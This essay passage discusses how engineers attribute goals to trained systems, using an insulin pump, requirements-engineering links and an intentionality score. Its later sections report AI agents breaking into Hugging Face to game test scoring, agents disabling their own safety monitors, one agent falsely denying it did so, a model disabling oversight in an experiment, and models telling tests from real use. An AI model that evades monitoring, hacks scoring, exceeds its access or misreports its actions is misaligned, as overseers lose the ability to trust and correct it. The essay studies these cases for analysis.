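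His example is reverse thrust, which Letier and van Lamsweerde also analysed. It should be available only when the aircraft is on the ground. The engineers might put a switch on each main undercarriage strut and require both switches to register weight. But a switch can break, so they also accept one switch together with a wheel that is turning fast enough. They must also consider aquaplaning, and crosswind landings, which may put weight on only one strut. Each condition in the finished code has a reason, because somebody thought of the case it handles.

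A trained system has no such chain of reasons, but Ashmore thinks engineers should still consider the intent behind a requirement. They can list the cases that matter and check how the training data represent each one and how the tests cover it. For the pump, the list would include a wearer who needs twelve units, and engineers would find nobody like her in the records. Some gaps are hard to fill because collecting data on failures can be difficult or unethical, as it would be if a clinic let cannulas slip out on purpose.

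This is a good use of intent, but an engineer learns less from it than she did from the old chain. If the trained pump passes a test with a simulated twelve-unit wearer, she knows it gave the right dose in that case. She doesn't know what in the program produced the dose, or whether a slightly different meal would have changed it.

### What the designers still decide

People choose the data, the training objective and the tests, and they usually have reasons for these choices. A three-member panel that included Yu made this point at a 2024 workshop on i*, using the example of blind auditions. An orchestra that wants good players needs to hear candidates play but doesn't need to know their gender, ethnicity or age. *Opportunities and Challenges for GORE in the era of Learning-based AI* (Breaux, Guizzardi and colleagues, 2024; GORE is goal-oriented requirements engineering) reports that the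 goals behind a trained system similarly determine which features of the data should count and whether the data are good enough. Without those goals, nobody could say whether the system was working correctly or was biased.

But a sensible choice can produce behaviour that nobody chose. TokenFeed (2026), a news site, reports a harmless example. OpenAI found that its models were mentioning goblins and gremlins oddly often. The habit began in a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, where training happened to reward metaphors about such creatures. The habit spread beyond that personality, although the rewards applied only to it. OpenAI eventually instructed its coding tool never to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres or pigeons.

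How far Yu's "embodied intent" applies to the trained pump depends on how specific the intent is. Van de Poel and Kroes required that people design a thing for a value and that its properties can help to achieve that value. The pump can meet both conditions for the broad goal of keeping glucose near the target, but it fails the first for the nine-unit ceiling, because nobody designed the ceiling for anything. Some of the pump's behavior may also reflect the reasons of people other than its designers. If the nurses gave slightly less insulin in the evening because they feared low glucose overnight, the program will probably copy the reduction, though the designers may never have heard of the nurses' reason for it.

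The design rationale also still works as a standard, since a pump that underdoses large wearers is failing at what people made it for. But it is much weaker evidence of what the pump will do. Training fits behaviour to an objective, so the pump will probably do well with wearers and meals like those in the records. For other wearers or meals, the designers' intentions are little help in predicting its doses.

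Engineers therefore have to rely more on attributing goals from the outside. This never required a designer, and McCarthy thought it most useful for things whose structure people know very incompletely. A trained program is an odd case because the manufacturer can print out every number in it, yet an engineer can't read its goals from those numbers. She has to watch what the program does and change its surroundings, as in the tests that distinguish a goal from a fixed rule.

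### Programming links and learning links

Requirements engineers noticed the difficulty before AI agents were common. Horkoff (2022), in *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, listed uncertainty and incomplete specifications among the new characteristics of machine learning software, and asked whether the field's concepts would apply as they were, with changes, or not at all. Yu (2024) proposed extending the existing concepts by adding two links to i*, each running from an actor that gains an ability to an actor that helps it do so. DEVELOPS-THRU is for abilities that come from explicit programming, and LEARNS-THRU is for those that come from examples.

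The links apply to people too. Someone who follows written instructions for an exercise regime has undergone development in Yu's sense, while someone who gradually forms a habit of working out has learned. Many machines need both links. In the wellness app, the function that reminds a busy user to move learns from her activity patterns. Programmers also develop it, and they depend on health experts for knowledge about effective nudging. If the reminders annoy her, an analyst can follow the links to find out whether the problem came from her data, the experts' advice or the programmers.

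For the trained pump, the Role "decide the dose" would have a learning link to the manufacturer's training team, which would depend on the hospital for dose records. An analyst can trace the nine-unit ceiling along this path to a hospital with no large-dose patients. The path also shows who can do something about it. The wearer's clinic can't retrain the program, but the training team can ask another hospital for records. Yu lists this use, saying that the links should help trace problems to their sources and find actors who are responsible or able to put things right.

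The links show where an ability came from but not what the machine learned. A diagram with a correct learning link would look the same whether the ceiling was nine units or 90. Yu partly makes up for this by expecting AI systems, like people, to fall short of their Roles, because many of these systems work on probabilistic principles. But reading the trained program won't reveal a shortfall, so the analyst has to test for it.

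Yu claims that machines qualify as agents because they embody design intents and rationales. Later in the same paper, he says that AI systems will embody human biases and emotions because they learn from humans, but he does not revise the earlier claim. Designers may not have intended those biases or emotions. If "embody" covers both cases, then embodying something is no longer a reason to treat a machine as an agent with its designers' goals. Yu's outside attribution does not need that reason, and probably cannot rely on it for trained systems.

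### Seeing faces in the clouds

The 2024 panel disagreed about how far to take this, though Breaux and colleagues do not say which panellist held which view. One worry was that people may see intentions and reasoning in an AI system that has neither, much as they see faces in clouds and stains (pareidolia). On this view, it is safer to model AI as a tool that enables people to do things than as an agent on a par with humans. The panel was also sceptical about granting AI autonomy, and its closing summary called the capabilities of such systems "limited or unpredictable at best".

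The word "limited" is now out of date. The panel's examples included itineraries that left out travel time, which it linked to a lack of common-sense reasoning. Less than two years later, an OpenAI model showed more than the appearance of reasoning when it disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart.

"Unpredictable" has proved much more accurate. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, reports that the same persistence that let the model work for long periods also gave it more opportunities for unwanted actions. The designers had wanted this persistence and trained for it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) adds that the company's existing tests had not captured these failures. OpenAI paused access, built new tests based on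 the failures, and then restored limited use.

Calling AI a tool is a useful reminder that people remain answerable for the results, but it can mislead people trying to predict what an AI system will do, since ordinary tools don't try to do anything on their own. One view on the panel was that requirements engineers should decide how much freedom each actor gets, human or not. That seems the more practical position now that companies let AI agents (programs that use a language model to take actions on a computer) work for hours without supervision.

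The panel also raised the problem that sometimes neither the designer nor the user has written down the goal. Someone who asks an AI system to write an email may never say what the email is for, so nobody can check whether the text serves its purpose. Developers usually measure a trained system by how often it gives the right answer, which works poorly when the user has not said what would count as right.

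### Lessons from a chimpanzee

Pareidolia is a general risk, but it takes evidence to show whether a particular researcher has fallen for it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that conflict with what people want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Researchers who had raised such animals almost as their own children recorded the most impressive moments without asking how often they would happen by chance.

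The psychologist Herb Terrace ended the excitement with videos of his own chimpanzee, Nim. He had hoped Nim would become an interpreter, but the videos showed him that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim's signs. Nim's longest "sentence" had sixteen signs, nearly all of them "give", "orange", "me" and "eat" in no particular order. Nim may have learned only that making many signs got him the orange sooner.

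Summerfield and colleagues criticise much of the work on scheming for relying on striking anecdotes, using too few control conditions, lacking a clear theory of what would count as evidence, and describing results in mental language they don't justify. In one well-known experiment, researchers gave a model a goal and told it that nothing else mattered. The model then learned that its developers wanted something different, and sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism. This behaviour is worrying, but it is weak evidence that the model has a goal of its own, because the instruction alone could explain it. Summerfield and colleagues also distinguish capability from propensity, because a model that can deceive when told to may have no tendency to deceive otherwise.

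The critics say they want better methods because they take the danger seriously. At least one researcher who helped start this line of experiments welcomed the criticism and agreed that later work should be more rigorous. Early demonstrations still have some value, since a single clear case is enough to show that something can happen. AI researchers also have an advantage over Terrace, who had only one chimpanzee, Nim. They can run the same model a thousand times with one sentence of its instructions changed.

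### The motives of OpenAI's agents

A year after that paper, investigators had to attribute goals to AI agents that nobody had instructed to misbehave. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Early reports, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, said that the agents had wanted to steal the test's solutions. The Decoder's article also described a proposal from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, for independent researchers to investigate what "motives" lay behind such incidents and how training and the conditions of use had produced them.

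Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reached a different answer in the inquiry that followed, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The main motive of the agents that joined the attack seemed to be learning how the test was scored, more than stealing answers. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and the reasoning they wrote down as they worked. About 1,200 agents had been communicating, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and about 700 joined the attack.

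The difference matters for prediction. Cotra says in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* that within four hours the agents had a way to pass any of the tasks. If they had wanted only answers, we would expect them to have stopped there. They carried on for days because they believed that the scoring would also check how they had obtained each answer, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Like the nurse's remark about the pump, this explains behaviour by a goal and a false belief.

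Critics accused people who discussed the incident this way of treating the agents as human. Cotra replied that the agents' drives are in many ways alien, but that it would be silly not to speak of motives and goals. Developers first train such models to imitate human writing, which gives them concepts like sacrifice, and then reward them for succeeding at difficult tasks, which leads them to pursue goals flexibly. This argument, somewhat like Yu's, relies on the agents' origins, but not on any designer's reasons for the particular behaviour.

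The agents told each other to "hold" or "go" and vetoed one another's plans, and for a time Cotra and her colleagues could not tell how much of this talk was functional and how much was "weird play-acting". They settled the question by tracing projects from one agent to the next, and found that agents mostly obeyed the vetoes and that later agents built on what earlier ones had found out. The ape researchers neglected this sort of check, which compares what is said with what happens next.

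OpenAI had trained the agents to keep trying even when a task looked impossible, and a large share of the training tasks were accidentally impossible. According to Cotra, OpenAI's account indicates that training had directly rewarded some of the behaviours involved. She adds that it could not have rewarded the plan as a whole, since the agents had never attacked Hugging Face in training. An engineer can therefore explain the persistence by what the designers intended and some of the behaviours by what training rewarded, but no designer's rationale explains the attack.

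The inquiry falls short of what Summerfield's group asked for in one important way, because OpenAI had shut down the main model involved and nobody could change one condition and run it again. Cotra thinks the impossible tasks mattered more than the subject of computer security, partly because an agent with an impossible biology task had also broken out and cheated. Without new trials, this remains a well-informed guess. Wijk and colleagues also had to let AI systems do much of the reading, including a model that had taken part in the attack. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models, search the training data and test what happens when developers leave parts of the data out. For a trained system, these methods are the closest equivalent to looking up the reason for its behavior in a design file.

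### Two explanations for a missing monitor

In October 2026, OpenAI described two agents that had weakened the systems meant to catch misbehaviour. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one agent switched off automatic alerts to the security team while repairing some software. It treated an earlier instruction not to send messages as a reason to switch them off, although that instruction concerned a different job. The other agent was moving a program and removed its monitor to match a reference version, then falsely told the user that it had not. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards.

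OpenAI said that this could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation". According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), the company had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. Its developers can consult the objectives and data they chose, but they are otherwise in much the same position as any other observer, because no document records what the agent was trying to do when it removed the monitor.

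The two explanations predict the same action in these cases, just as a goal and a fixed rule did for the thermostat. They predict different actions in other cases, which is presumably why OpenAI is developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring. Suppose researchers give an agent 100 programs to move. The reference version lacks a monitor in 50 of them and something harmless, such as a counter of daily users, in the other 50. An agent that is only copying too literally should remove about as many counters as monitors. If it removes ten monitors and one counter, over-literal copying is no longer a good explanation.

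The false denial is harder to interpret. The agent may have wanted to hide what it had done, or it may have lost track of its changes and given the answer that would have been true if it had done the job successfully. Researchers could check whether the agent gives equally false reports about counters. Unlike a thermostat, though, an agent might recognize the trial, keep every monitor during it, and behave differently at work. Summerfield and colleagues cite research in which models were good at telling tests from real use.

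### Scoring how intentional a system is

Some researchers would rather measure the general tendency than argue over each incident. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose that evaluators score an AI system from 0 to 4 on each of five dimensions. Purpose means that its behaviour centres on a stable objective, and foresight that it anticipates consequences. Volition means that it starts things without being asked. Temporal commitment is persistence through time and interruptions, and coherence is consistency between means and ends. The overall score is

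(purpose + foresight + volition + commitment + coherence) ÷ 5.

A system that scores below 1 is at level 0, and levels 1 to 4 begin at scores of 1, 2, 3 and 3.6. Systems at higher levels should get more supervision. For example, a hypothetical assistant that drafts and revises contracts scores about 3.0, which puts it at level 3, so a lawyer should have to approve its key clauses. The levels do not indicate whether a system is conscious or a legal person.

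A small disagreement between evaluators can change a system's level. If the contract assistant scores 3 on everything, but a second evaluator gives it 2 for foresight, its average falls to 2.8 and it drops to level 2. Chiappetta and Mahari say that the thresholds are provisional, that nobody has yet validated the method, and that they don't know how well evaluators would agree. A system might also behave differently when it is being scored. Averaging can hide a dangerous combination of scores, since a system with 0 for foresight and 4 for everything else gets 3.2, the same as a more balanced system could. Chiappetta and Mahari partly address this by recommending separate limits for separate dimensions, such as less memory for a system that persists too long.

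Their title is right about the amount of goal-directed behaviour. Developers decide how much memory an agent has, how far ahead it plans and which tools it can use, and OpenAI chose to train for persistence. But the title's claim doesn't extend to which goal the agent pursues. An agent that works persistently on a proof could get the same profile as one that works persistently on the scoring of its own test.

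A low score may not be reassuring either. Chiappetta and Mahari expect that at the lower levels people can usually trace responsibility to a developer, an operator or a user, so ordinary monitoring is enough. An evaluator might give the trained insulin pump 3 for purpose, 1 for foresight, 0 for volition, and 2 each for commitment and coherence. The average is 1.6, or level 1. But the pump will still give nine units to a wearer who needs twelve, and nobody at the manufacturer will remember deciding that it should.
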